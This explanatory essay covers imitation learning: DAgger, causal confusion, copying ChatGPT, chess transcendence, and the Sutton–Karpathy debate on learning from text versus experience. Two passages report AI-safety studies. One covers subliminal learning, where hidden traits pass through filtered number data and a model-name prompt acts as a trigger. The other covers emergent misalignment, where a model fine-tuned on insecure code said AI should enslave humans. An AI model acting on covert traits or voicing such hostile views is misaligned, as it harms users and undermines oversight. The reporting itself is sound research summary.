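Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a floating track where the kart can fall off at any point. The model drove, and a person supplied the correct steering. With ordinary behaviour cloning, extra laps brought no improvement, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, which added about one lap of new data per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

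In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned player often got stuck right up against an obstacle, which its training data didn't cover. It learned to get out after it got stuck there during training and the expert labelled the situation.

With this method, the extra loss is at most about u × T × ε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert could always limit the damage to three steps, the extra loss over 100 steps at a 1% error rate would be at most about 3. If one mistake sends the car over a cliff, u is as large as T, and the limit again grows with the square of T.

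DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training and can judge situations without being in control. De Haan and colleagues point out that this can be dangerous with real cars, because the half-trained program has to drive. The reasoning behind DAgger also applies to language models, and is why Kumar and colleagues trained self-correction on a model's own mistakes.

### When errors need not compound

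In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic growth. Their result requires training with the logarithmic loss, the cross-entropy that language models use. The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation, and some setting of the model's weights must reproduce the expert exactly. The model must also use the same weights at every step, as language models do. Under these conditions, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of steps, even if every step earns its own reward. If the total reward has a fixed limit, as when a run either succeeds or fails, the number of demonstrations doesn't depend on the number of steps.

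In their proof, Foster and colleagues analyze whole runs instead of single steps. The learner and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. The logarithmic loss for a run is the sum of the losses for its steps, so training on the expert's runs reduces the chance of any disagreement during a run. With enough demonstrations, most runs contain no mistake that could compound. The older bound is still correct, but it assumes an error rate per step, while Foster and colleagues calculate how small the error becomes as demonstrations accumulate.

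In their experiments, models controlling a simulated walking robot and playing an Atari game did no worse relative to the expert on longer tasks. Simplified tests with text gave broadly similar but less clear-cut results.

People who write text don't meet the condition of always doing the same thing, since someone who writes two birthday messages to the same friend will word them differently. For experts whose choices vary, Foster and colleagues prove that the quadratic growth remains in the worst case when every step earns a reward, and that asking the expert again doesn't generally remove it. They also think the instability engineers report is probably real, and that current theory is too coarse to explain it.

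A further difficulty in robotics is that a continuous action, such as a steering angle, nearly always differs slightly from the expert's, whereas a token can match exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where the effect of a small push would normally fade by itself. The proof uses two systems with different experts, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. A policy that copies the expert closely enough in one system makes the other unstable.

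This result applies to every method that learns only from the expert's records and produces a smooth policy that either has no randomness or has the same randomness in every situation. Engineers can avoid it by using other kinds of policy, such as one that has the robot carry out several planned actions before it observes its surroundings again, or by collecting demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both approaches.

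### Braking because the light is on

A cloned policy can also fail because it relies on the wrong part of the input. De Haan and colleagues describe two models trained on the same drives. One gets camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both reach a low loss. On the road, the model with the covered dashboard brakes for pedestrians, while the other brakes only when the light is on. Since the light comes on only after braking, that model never starts to brake.

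This is causal confusion, in which a model treats something that accompanies the expert's action as its cause. In the recordings, the brake light and the braking nearly always occur together, so the light predicts braking very well. Once the model is driving, the light depends on the model's own actions, so it is useless for deciding when to brake.

Testing on other recordings doesn't reveal the fault, because the light predicts braking there too. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a realistic driving simulation, in which one model also received the car's recent path:

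| Input | Prediction error on unseen recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The model with more information predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse on all three measures, although the collision counts varied widely. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls a common form of this fault the copycat problem, in which the model repeats the previous action. A car that is stationary in a recording is usually still stationary a tenth of a second later, so a model that has learned this pattern predicts very well but may never pull away from a traffic light.

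Finding the real causes requires changing the situation and seeing what happens. If you switched the brake light on by hand, the expert would drive on as before. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could drive with any selection of its inputs. They then found the selection that worked, either by asking the expert a few questions or by using the rewards from trial runs. This took far fewer questions than DAgger. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where people looked while performing the task, so that the model learns which parts of the image mattered to them.

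### Style without competence

After ChatGPT appeared, many developers tried to copy it cheaply by fine-tuning smaller, freely available models on its answers. Some reported that their models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

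About 70 paid raters compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model wrote each one, and judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But training on a broad mix of ChatGPT's conversations did not improve scores on any of the tests of knowledge, programming and problem-solving. The scores below are for Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

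| Model | Before imitation | After a broad mix of conversations | After questions like those in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The copies mostly acquired ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a copy explained the difference between two training algorithms in the same tidy format as ChatGPT, but its explanation was completely wrong. The raters usually lacked the time or knowledge to notice such errors. The copies also picked up ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text.

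Gudibande and colleagues attribute the result to the small amount of imitation data, which was about a thousand times smaller than a typical pretraining set. A few thousand answers are enough to teach a model how to format a list, but the facts have to come from pretraining. Imitation can even do harm by training the model to guess. If a demonstration confidently names the singer of a song that the smaller model has learned nothing about, the update makes the model more likely to give confident names in general.

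Imitation works better for reasoning than these 2023 experiments suggest. Tian and colleagues greatly improved Qwen2.5 14B at mathematics by fine-tuning it on correct solutions from a newer model. A model that learned enough mathematics in pretraining can learn to use the steps in such solutions on other problems. The improvement from targeted questions in the table also shows that a model can acquire some competence from another model. So whether a model picks up competence or only its outward signs depends on what the demonstrations contain and what the model could already do.

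### Traits that nobody demonstrated

A model can also acquire something that no reader would find in its training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their study came out as a preprint before appearing in *Nature* in 2026 as "Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data" (Hughes, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*).

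*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the basic subliminal learning experiment. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without telling it about cats. In some cases, the student then names the cat as its favourite animal much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

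The instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. Training pushes the student towards the same numbers, which also changes some of its other answers because the same weights help produce them. Other researchers found that the effect disappears if the student doesn't train on the numbers where a teacher with the trait would differ from one without it. Cloud and colleagues saw the transfer only when teacher and student started from the same model or closely matched ones, which suggests that the numbers contain no information about cats that models in general could learn.

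Nief and colleagues tested how robust the effect is. They used 10,000 lists per training set and 50 questions about animals, with 100 answers to each. They fine-tuned with LoRA, a common way of training only a small set of additional weights. For each table of weights W, it learns two narrow tables, B and A, whose product it adds:

new weights = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

The number r, called the rank, sets how narrow the two tables are, and α scales their product. Before training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the share was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect was strongest at rank 8 for cats and at rank 64 for eagles, and it did not appear at any rank for dolphins. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

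The effect also depended on the prompt. During training, the input began with a standard sentence identifying the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. When the researchers left this sentence out of the test, the figure for wolves at rank 32 fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. In tests with cats and eagles, switching off the additional weights only while the model processed the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect, so the name had apparently come to trigger the trait.

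These results show that subliminal learning is fragile in small open models, but the word "artifact" in the title slightly overstates the evidence. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish its training method. Many developers also use LoRA, so a side effect of LoRA can still appear in real products. Someone reading the training data would not be able to spot the trait.

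In emergent misalignment, the training data are visibly bad, but the change in the model goes far beyond them. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 and published a version in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of eight of these questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

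*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code for users who wanted it for teaching. The insecure code was much the same in the teaching examples as in the original ones, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. One explanation is that an assistant that secretly hands over dangerous code is a recognisable type of character, and training that makes this character more probable also makes its other behaviour more probable. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the change as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. The two explanations are compatible, because safety training had made the helpful assistant much more likely than other characters.

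Four in five answers to those questions were still acceptable, even though the questions were chosen to bring out the effect, so the model's answers had not become consistently hostile. But developers who check only whether fine-tuning taught the intended skill would miss a change like this.

### How a copy can beat the players it copied

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that an imitator is generally not meant to outperform its expert. It can do so, however, if it learns from several experts whose mistakes cancel out. *Transcendence* (2024), by Edwin Zhang and colleagues, shows how this happens in a language model trained on records of chess games.

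Suppose half of all players find the best move in a certain position, and 10% choose each of five worse moves. A model that matches these frequencies gives the best move a probability of 50%. If the software picks moves at random according to these probabilities, the model plays like an average player. If it always picks the most probable move, it plays the best move every time, although no player in the data does.

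Software can also go part of the way with a setting called temperature. It raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are squared:

probability of the best move = 0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 5 × 0.1²) = 0.83

At 0.25 it is 0.99. The weights are the same throughout, so the improvement comes from how the software uses the model's output.

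Zhang and colleagues trained one model only on chess games by players rated up to 1,000, which is beginner level. At a sampling temperature close to zero, it played at a rating of about 1,500. Another model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, didn't clearly outperform them. The researchers attribute this to its data having less of the variety the method depends on.

Always playing the most common move fails when people share a mistake. If 60% of players fall into the same trap and 40% find the best move, a model that uses this method falls into the trap every time and does worse than the average player. The same would happen with a question that most people answer with the same misconception. The method also can't find a good move that hardly anybody plays.

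AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, learned first from demonstrations and then from playing. DeepMind used behaviour cloning to train a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it predicted their next move correctly 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made the moves from won games more probable. The resulting network beat the purely cloned one in more than 80% of their games. In matches, though, AlphaGo used the cloned network to suggest moves to a search program that looked ahead. The cloned network did this better than the stronger network, probably because people try a wider range of promising moves.

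In 2017 DeepMind stopped using human games. AlphaGo Zero started from random play with only the rules, and after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games, and it predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but was worse at winning. Later that year, AlphaZero used the same approach as AlphaGo Zero for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and beat the leading programs in all three.

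Part of AlphaZero's training resembles behaviour cloning. The network suggests moves, a search explores where they lead, and the search usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The program then trains the network to predict the search's choice, using cross-entropy, and also to predict who will win. The search takes the expert's place and, as in DAgger, labels positions that the network has reached itself. Unlike a human expert, the search improves whenever the network does, so the network isn't imitating a demonstrator of fixed skill. The method works because a computer can use the rules of a board game to try out any move and determine who won.

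## Is training on human text different in kind from learning by experience?

AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, surpassed the earlier AlphaGo, which had started from them. Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning with Andrew Barto, expects that systems that learn from the consequences of their own actions will likewise overtake language models trained on what people have written. He argued this with Patel in the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, and others, including Andrej Karpathy, soon joined the argument.

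### Sutton's case

Sutton describes pretraining as training on examples of the form "here's a situation, and here's what a person did". A chess program has the goal of winning, so a move is right if it helps the program win. A language model in pretraining has a text to match but no goal that the text serves, so Sutton concludes that there is no right thing for it to say. For the same reason, he rejects the common view that pretraining gives a model prior knowledge for later learning. He argues that prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, which requires some truth to check the guess against.

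Sutton also says that language models don't predict what their own output will lead to. Patel objected that a chatbot can give a sensible answer when asked how a user is likely to respond. Sutton replied that the model still won't be surprised if the user responds differently, because it won't change as a result. Patel then asked whether next-token prediction does exactly this, since the model predicts a token and then updates on the surprise. Sutton answered, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." In his view, the next token is what the model should say, not the world's response to it.

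The argument about goals applies better to pretraining than to a finished model. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for a correct proof or a working program, and Patel pointed out that models had by then won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he said mathematics is different because it involves computing what follows from assumptions, whereas a system has to learn what its actions do in the physical world. The two subjects do differ in this way, but the difference no longer separates language models from learners that have goals.

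His remark about surprise is true of a released model with fixed weights, but not of a model in training.

### From Turing's child machine to the "Era of Experience"

Sutton sees himself as a traditionalist. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he traces the idea of machines that learn from experience to Alan Turing's first public talk on AI, in 1947. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and guessed that educating the program would take about as much work as educating a child.

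Turing's plan only partly fits Sutton's side, because it relies on a teacher. FutureLearn's *Alan Turing and imitation* recounts that in the 1947 lecture he wanted a machine that would learn from experience and also adapt to the standards of the people it dealt with. KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game* notes that he wrote in 1948 of education by rewards and punishments. In 1950 he used the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to argue that a pupil can do without the usual senses as long as communication goes in both directions. Pretraining differs from the teaching he described because the model only reads, so communication goes in one direction.

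Sutton and David Silver, his former student, who worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, gave the idea its current name in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They define experience as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. They expect the amount of it to far exceed that of human text, because good text is running out while an agent's own data can improve as the agent does. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a program for formal mathematics, which started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with proof-checking software. Only about one proof in a thousand was human, but Sutton's critics can also cite the example, because AlphaProof started from those human proofs.

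Silver and Sutton also distinguish two ways people can supply a reward. An expert who reads a cake recipe and scores it is judging in advance, while someone who eats the cake and says how it tasted is reporting a consequence. An agent trained on the first kind of reward can't discover a method that the expert fails to appreciate. A lot of training on human preferences uses this first kind, because the raters compare answers without trying them out.

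"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics, and that only contact with the world could get either agent past these explanations. However, people 5,000 years ago had plenty of contact with the world, and belief in spirits still lasted a very long time. Physics advanced when people designed experiments and wrote down the results for others to build on, so the example supports learning from text as well as from experience.

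### Is imitation reinforcement learning in miniature?

Patel argued in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that there is no sharp line between imitation learning and reinforcement learning, because imitation learning is reinforcement learning with a very short horizon: "The episode is a token long." The model guesses the next token and gets a reward based on how good the guess was.

This can be checked with the policy gradient. Call the token in the text x and its probability p(x). Suppose the software picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the reward is 1 if it picks x and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then simply p(x), and training changes the weights along its slope:

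slope of p(x) = p(x) × slope of log p(x)

Ordinary pretraining follows the direction of the last term, since its loss is −log p(x). Patel is therefore right that, for a single example, both methods push the weights the same way. But the push from the reward is only p(x) times as large, as the table shows for the score of the token in the text.

| Probability of the token in the text | Push in pretraining | Average push with a reward for matching |
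|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

At a probability of 0.01, the average step with a reward for matching is a hundred times smaller than the pretraining step, because 99 guesses in 100 miss and change nothing, while the one that hits gives the full pretraining step. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens would need about 250,000 guesses for each hit. Pretraining doesn't need guesses because the text already contains the answer. The table also shows that "updating on the surprise" describes only pretraining. With a reward for matching, the least probable tokens hardly change the weights on average, and the largest average step comes at a probability of 0.5.

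The gap disappears if the reward for a hit is 1 ÷ p(x), which is 100 points for a token with a probability of 0.01. The average update is then exactly the same as in pretraining. So Patel's claim can be made precise, but only with an odd reward that depends on the model's own probabilities.

Over many examples, pretraining and a reward for matching the text can even push the model in different directions. Suppose again that "Instead of turning left, she turned" continues with "right" in 70% of cases, "around" in 20% and "back" in 10%. Once the model's probabilities match these figures, the pretraining updates cancel out. A reward of 1 for each match still pushes the score of "right" up by 0.11 on average, because a model that always picks "right" collects the most reward. Pretraining therefore reproduces the variety in what people write, while the reward would train the model to give the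 most common continuation every time.

The formula doesn't show where the preceding text comes from. In pretraining, someone else wrote that text, and the next input contains the author's word whatever the model predicted, so the model doesn't practice continuing from its own mistakes. When reinforcement learning scores a whole answer, each token the model picks becomes part of the input for the next, so a bad first step can spoil the rest of the answer.

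A guess in pretraining also has no effect on the text that follows. Whether the model favours "right" or "back", the woman in the sentence turns the way the author wrote. Reinforcement learning with one-token episodes is a legitimate special case, but it lacks what Sutton means by experience, in which the learner's actions affect what it observes next.

Patel has a better, practical argument. He says nobody could have trained a model to win gold at the Olympiad by reinforcement learning from scratch, because the model must get some answers right before there is anything to reward. He borrows a comparison of pretraining text to fossil fuel from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The supply of fossil fuel is limited, but no country could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels without it. Sutton answers that people who start from human knowledge have always become locked into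 it and lost to methods that scale better. He admits he is speculating about why.

### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy described an early project he worked on at OpenAI, an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. He said the project came far too early because an agent that types and clicks more or less at random earns too few rewards to learn from. Developers now train such agents on top of language models.

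Karpathy only partly agrees with Sutton about animals. Hua's *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts* dates Karpathy's written reply, "Animals vs Ghosts", to 1 October 2025. In the text reposted by MarketNews, Karpathy accepts that supervised learning, in which every input comes with the correct output, is nearly absent among animals. But he told Patel that animals also do very little reinforcement learning, the kind Sutton puts at the centre, and that they use it mostly for simple motor tasks. Nor does he think that animals start from scratch. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, which it can't have learned by trial and error. Evolution prepared the zebra, and engineers can't rerun evolution. They can train a model to imitate internet documents, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution", and get a starting point from which reinforcement learning works. Because the process is so different,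 he thinks the result is a different kind of intelligence, closer to a ghost than to an animal.

Patel objected that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every synapse. He argued that evolution must therefore supply more a way of learning than knowledge, whereas pretraining fills the weights with knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks pretraining both stores facts and builds general procedures, such as those behind in-context learning, and that models might do better with fewer of the facts. The blogger Zvi replied in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that evolution does provide a lot of knowledge, or at least the seeds of it, in remarkably few bits. The zebra, which can run soon after birth, is a good example of this.

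The order is also reversed, as Patel had noted in his written reply to Sutton. Evolution produced animals that pursue rewards, some of which can imitate when it suits them, whereas developers first train a model to imitate and add rewards later.

### Do animals and children learn by imitation?

Sutton told Patel that psychologists know of no basic learning process in animals called imitation. Patel thought babies obviously try to copy their mother's mouth movements. For the first weeks of life, the evidence favours Sutton. Starting in the 1970s, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that very young babies copied facial gestures, including some babies less than an hour old. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a 2016 study that tested 100 newborns at four ages and found no sign of imitation. Meltzoff and others criticised its methods, but a 2021 analysis of all the studies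 concluded that differences in method didn't explain the failures to find imitation. It also found that a few laboratories were more likely than the rest to get large positive effects, and that positive results were more likely to be published.

Older children may still imitate. If they learn to do so by association, from seeing and making the same movement at the same time, then Sutton and Patel are both partly right. Imitation would be built from the kind of learning that made Pavlov's dogs salivate, so it would not be a basic process, but it would still let children learn things they could never have found out alone.

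For other animals, Sutton's claim is too strong. Researchers have reported imitation in dogs, pigeons, budgerigars and quail, and in chimpanzees raised by people. Some birds, whales and dolphins copy sounds.

Sutton made the point more carefully in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview with him and Javed, his former student and Oak Lab co-founder. He said that no animal gets examples of how its muscles should twitch. A pupil can hear that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can tell her which mouth movements will produce the word. Javed added that if he copied Sutton's mouth movements exactly, he would make a different sound, because his mouth is a different shape.

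A child learning to speak has to find the right movements by trying, whereas a language model's training target is already in tokens, the same form as its output. This difference doesn't mean that people learn little from examples. A pupil who can already speak can learn from a teacher to answer "Paris" instead of "Lyon" without any more practice at forming words.

People also depend on skills that nobody could safely work out alone. Patel gave the example of seal hunting in the Arctic, which comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. The encyclopedia's example is cassava, a plant that contains cyanide. People in many parts of Africa and South America make it safe by cutting, soaking and drying it in a set order, with little idea of why this works. A cook who left out one step at a time to learn which ones mattered would risk cyanide poisoning. Sutton agreed with Patel about such learning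 from others, but called it a small thing on top of trial and error and prediction. It may be small in a squirrel, but it is central to a system whose pretraining consists almost entirely of what people have passed on.

But people can learn a skill from others without copying their movements. The groups that built spaghetti towers did as well after seeing only a finished tower as after watching the builders. Learning to make a stone hand axe takes hundreds of hours of practice, so watching can't be enough. The encyclopedia suggests that copying the exact form of a movement matters more for gestures, such as the okay sign, than for technology. These findings support Patel in one respect, because they show that people can learn a great deal from finished products, which are what pretraining offers. They also support Sutton, because the groups then had to get their own towers to stand.

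### What counts as experience?

Some of this dispute is factual, and evidence has settled or could settle parts of it. Newborns probably don't imitate. Pretraining helps later reinforcement learning in existing systems. No one knows whether a system that starts without human text will eventually do better outside board games. AlphaZero is weak evidence that one will, because it had the exact rules of its games.

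By 2026 the two sides were also closer than the interview with Patel suggests. Javed said that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, as long as the model kept learning afterwards. Sutton said that prior knowledge and new learning should help each other, though in practice they had worked against each other. The remaining disagreement is about engineering. Patel wouldn't be surprised if fairly simple additions to language models came close to continual learning. Javed thinks that developers would have to train a new model from scratch, with algorithms that learn how to learn while learning everything else.

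The rest of the answer depends on how "experience" is defined. Silver and Sutton's definition excludes pretraining, so no experiment could show that pretraining is experience in their sense. But their definition does allow experience to include human material. They remark in a footnote that a dog learns entirely from experience and that people are part of that experience, and Javed wants machines to learn about human culture in the same way.

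Suppose an agent follows a link and trains on the page it finds, while developers give the same page to an identical model. Both train on the same tokens and get the same update. But only the agent reached the page through its own action, and what it learned there may affect which link it follows next. Over time this can make a measurable difference, as it did for the driving program that improved once its training included situations it had got into itself.

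The stages of a model's life differ on several such points at once:

| Situation | Whose actions produce the data? | What provides the feedback? | Does the learner change lastingly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The writers' | The next token of the text | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on preferences | The model's | People's judgements, or a model of them | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on code | The model's | The result of running the code | Yes |
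| A released agent that runs code | The model's | Error messages in its input | No, unless software saves notes |
| A child building a tower | The child's | The tower stands or falls | Yes |

The released agent is the hardest to classify, and Sutton has treated such cases in two ways. He and Silver wrote in a paper that a system can learn by trial and error through any kind of adaptation, including to feedback in its input. When a Sequoia interviewer mentioned in-context learning in 2026, Sutton answered that the weights never change.

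## Does training deserve the name "learning"?

Sutton's two answers reflect two ideas of learning. A system learns in the first sense if it adapts to feedback in any way, and in the second only if something inside it also changes permanently. Other fields have their own definitions, and Barron et al. (2015) think each is useful for some purposes, as long as researchers make clear which one they are using.

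### Four definitions

Engineers usually quote the definition of learning in Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook, under which a program learns from experience E, with respect to tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. For a checkers program, T is playing the game, P is how often it wins, and E is the games it plays against itself. The definition always refers to a particular task, so Llama 2's extra training in programming counts as learning to program but not as learning common sense, at which the model got worse.

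An older definition describes machine learning as giving computers "the ability to learn without being explicitly programmed". Textbooks and websites credit it to a 1959 article by Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early checkers program. Kodelja (2019), in *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?*, points out that the article doesn't contain this definition. Samuel wrote about programming a computer to behave in a way that we would call learning in a person or an animal.

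The psychologist Jan De Houwer defines learning as a change in behaviour that results from regularities in the environment. A regularity is anything more than one stimulus at one moment, such as a noise that recurs or a tone that comes before food. Someone who jumps at the first loud bang but no longer jumps at the twentieth has learned, because the change came from the repetition rather than from any single bang. Unlike Mitchell's, this definition doesn't require improvement, so a model that comes to repeat a popular misconception because the training text is full of it has still learned.

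De Houwer's definition leaves out changes inside the learner, because they are hard to observe and differ between kinds of system. His 2013 version covered only living organisms. Burgos (2018), in *Is a Nervous System Necessary for Learning?*, found that definitions based on behaviour tend to have this restriction, which excludes machines. In 2022 De Houwer and Sean Hughes removed the restriction in *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups*. De Houwer calls the new version "mechanism-free" in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, and says it lets scientists who study different systems compare their results.

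Philosophers of education mostly define learning as acquiring knowledge, traditionally understood as true belief held for good reason. This definition is stricter than everyday speech. As Kodelja explains, the philosopher Israel Scheffler noted that a person can learn something false. A pupil whose textbook wrongly dates the first Moon landing to 1968 has learned that date in Scheffler's sense, but she has acquired only a belief. There is also practical knowledge, such as how to play the piano, and philosophers disagree about whether it depends on knowing facts.

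The fourth definition treats learning as becoming a participant in what other people do. In 1998 the education researcher Anna Sfard contrasted this "participation" metaphor with the more familiar "acquisition" metaphor, in which a learner acquires knowledge the way people acquire goods. A child who learns to count can then go shopping, keep score in a game and work out how old she is. Other people take part in these activities too and will object if she makes a mistake.

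### A line, a table, a model and a pupil

The simplest machine learning fits a line to points. *Wittgenstein and the Concept of Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (Vázquez Hernández, 2020), a University of Bergen thesis, shows how to do this with school records. The program predicts pupils' final grades from their earlier grades, weekly study time, absences and a few other numbers. It fits its line to 90% of the records and scores 86% when tested on the rest. It predicts 14.78 for one pupil who got 15, and 6 for another who got 0.

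A lookup table stores answers. One version of Samuel's checkers program worked this way, saving every board position it met together with a score. It soon played openings like a master, because the same openings keep coming up, but it was always poor in the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. The other version, which adjusted the weights in a formula for judging positions, was weak in the opening but soon played a good middle game.

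The table below applies the definitions to these two programs, a language model in pretraining and a pupil learning to multiply.

| Definition | Fitted line | Lookup table filled from games | Language model in pretraining | Pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement at a task (Mitchell) | Yes | Yes, for positions that recur | Yes, at predicting text | Yes, if extended to people |
| Changed behaviour, organisms only (2013) | No | No | No | Yes |
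| Changed behaviour, any system (2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acquiring knowledge | No | No | Disputed | Yes, if she has reasons for her answers |
| Joining a practice | No | No | No | Yes |

If Samuel had typed in all the positions and scores himself, the program would have played the same moves without having learned them. Mitchell's definition requires experience, and De Houwer and Hughes also distinguish learning from programming. Both definitions therefore depend on how a system came to behave as it does, not only on what it can do.

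A definition this broad may include too much. *Can machines really learn?* (Mind Matters, 2018) gives the example of a book whose binding has cracked with use, so that it falls open at the pages its owner consults most. Nobody thinks the book has learned anything. The article concludes that only things with minds can learn, and that "machine learning" is a metaphor for what the machines' users learn.

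The book is a problem for the extended definition because repeated use changes how it responds to being opened. De Houwer and Hughes distinguish learning from damage, and a cracked binding is damaged, but the damage also makes the book more convenient to use. *Learning*, a review that proposes a single definition for all disciplines, requires that the system process information from its environment. This probably excludes the book, though one would then have to explain why bending cardboard isn't processing information.

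A defender of the functional definition could accept that the book learns. Physicists use the same law to describe a falling teacup and the Moon's orbit without concluding that teacups and moons are the same kind of thing. But if a cracked binding can learn, then knowing that a model has learned tells you very little about it. You also need to know what it learned and whether this helps with new cases.

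### Memorising and generalising

Engineers check for this by testing a model on examples kept out of training. A model that does well on its training examples but badly on new ones is overfitted, which Vázquez Hernández describes as memorising without learning. This is a narrower use of "learning" than Mitchell's, De Houwer's or the everyday one, in which an actor who memorises Hamlet has learned his lines. It is clearer to say that an overfitted model has learned its examples but not the pattern behind them.

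In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and lorries, after replacing the labels with random ones. The networks still memorised the label assigned to every training photograph. They did no better than chance on new photographs, because the random labels were unrelated to what the photographs showed. The same networks did well on new photographs when they were trained on the real labels. A perfect score on the training data therefore doesn't show that a network has learned to recognise cats.

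A single network can also move from one kind of learning to the other. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained to add whole numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it got the training pairs right and nearly all the others wrong, much as a lookup table would. After thousands more updates, with a penalty on large weights, it got nearly all the other pairs right too.

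The researchers then worked out how the trained network did the sums. It represented each number as an angle on a circle, in fact on several circles at once, and combined the angles with formulas from school trigonometry such as

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

This works for the same reason you can add hours on a clock by turning the hand further. Unlike a lookup table, which covers only the pairs stored in it, this method gives an answer for every pair. The training text contained only sums and no trigonometry.

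Language models do some of each. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues measured how much language models can store by training small ones on random strings. Nothing in a random string helps to predict the rest of it, so a model can lower its loss only by memorising. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. At the same rate, the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, could store about 115 billion bits. Its pretraining text had 5.5 trillion tokens, so it could store about 0.02 bits per token. Even well-compressed text needs a hundred times as much, so the model can't be a lookup table of its training text.

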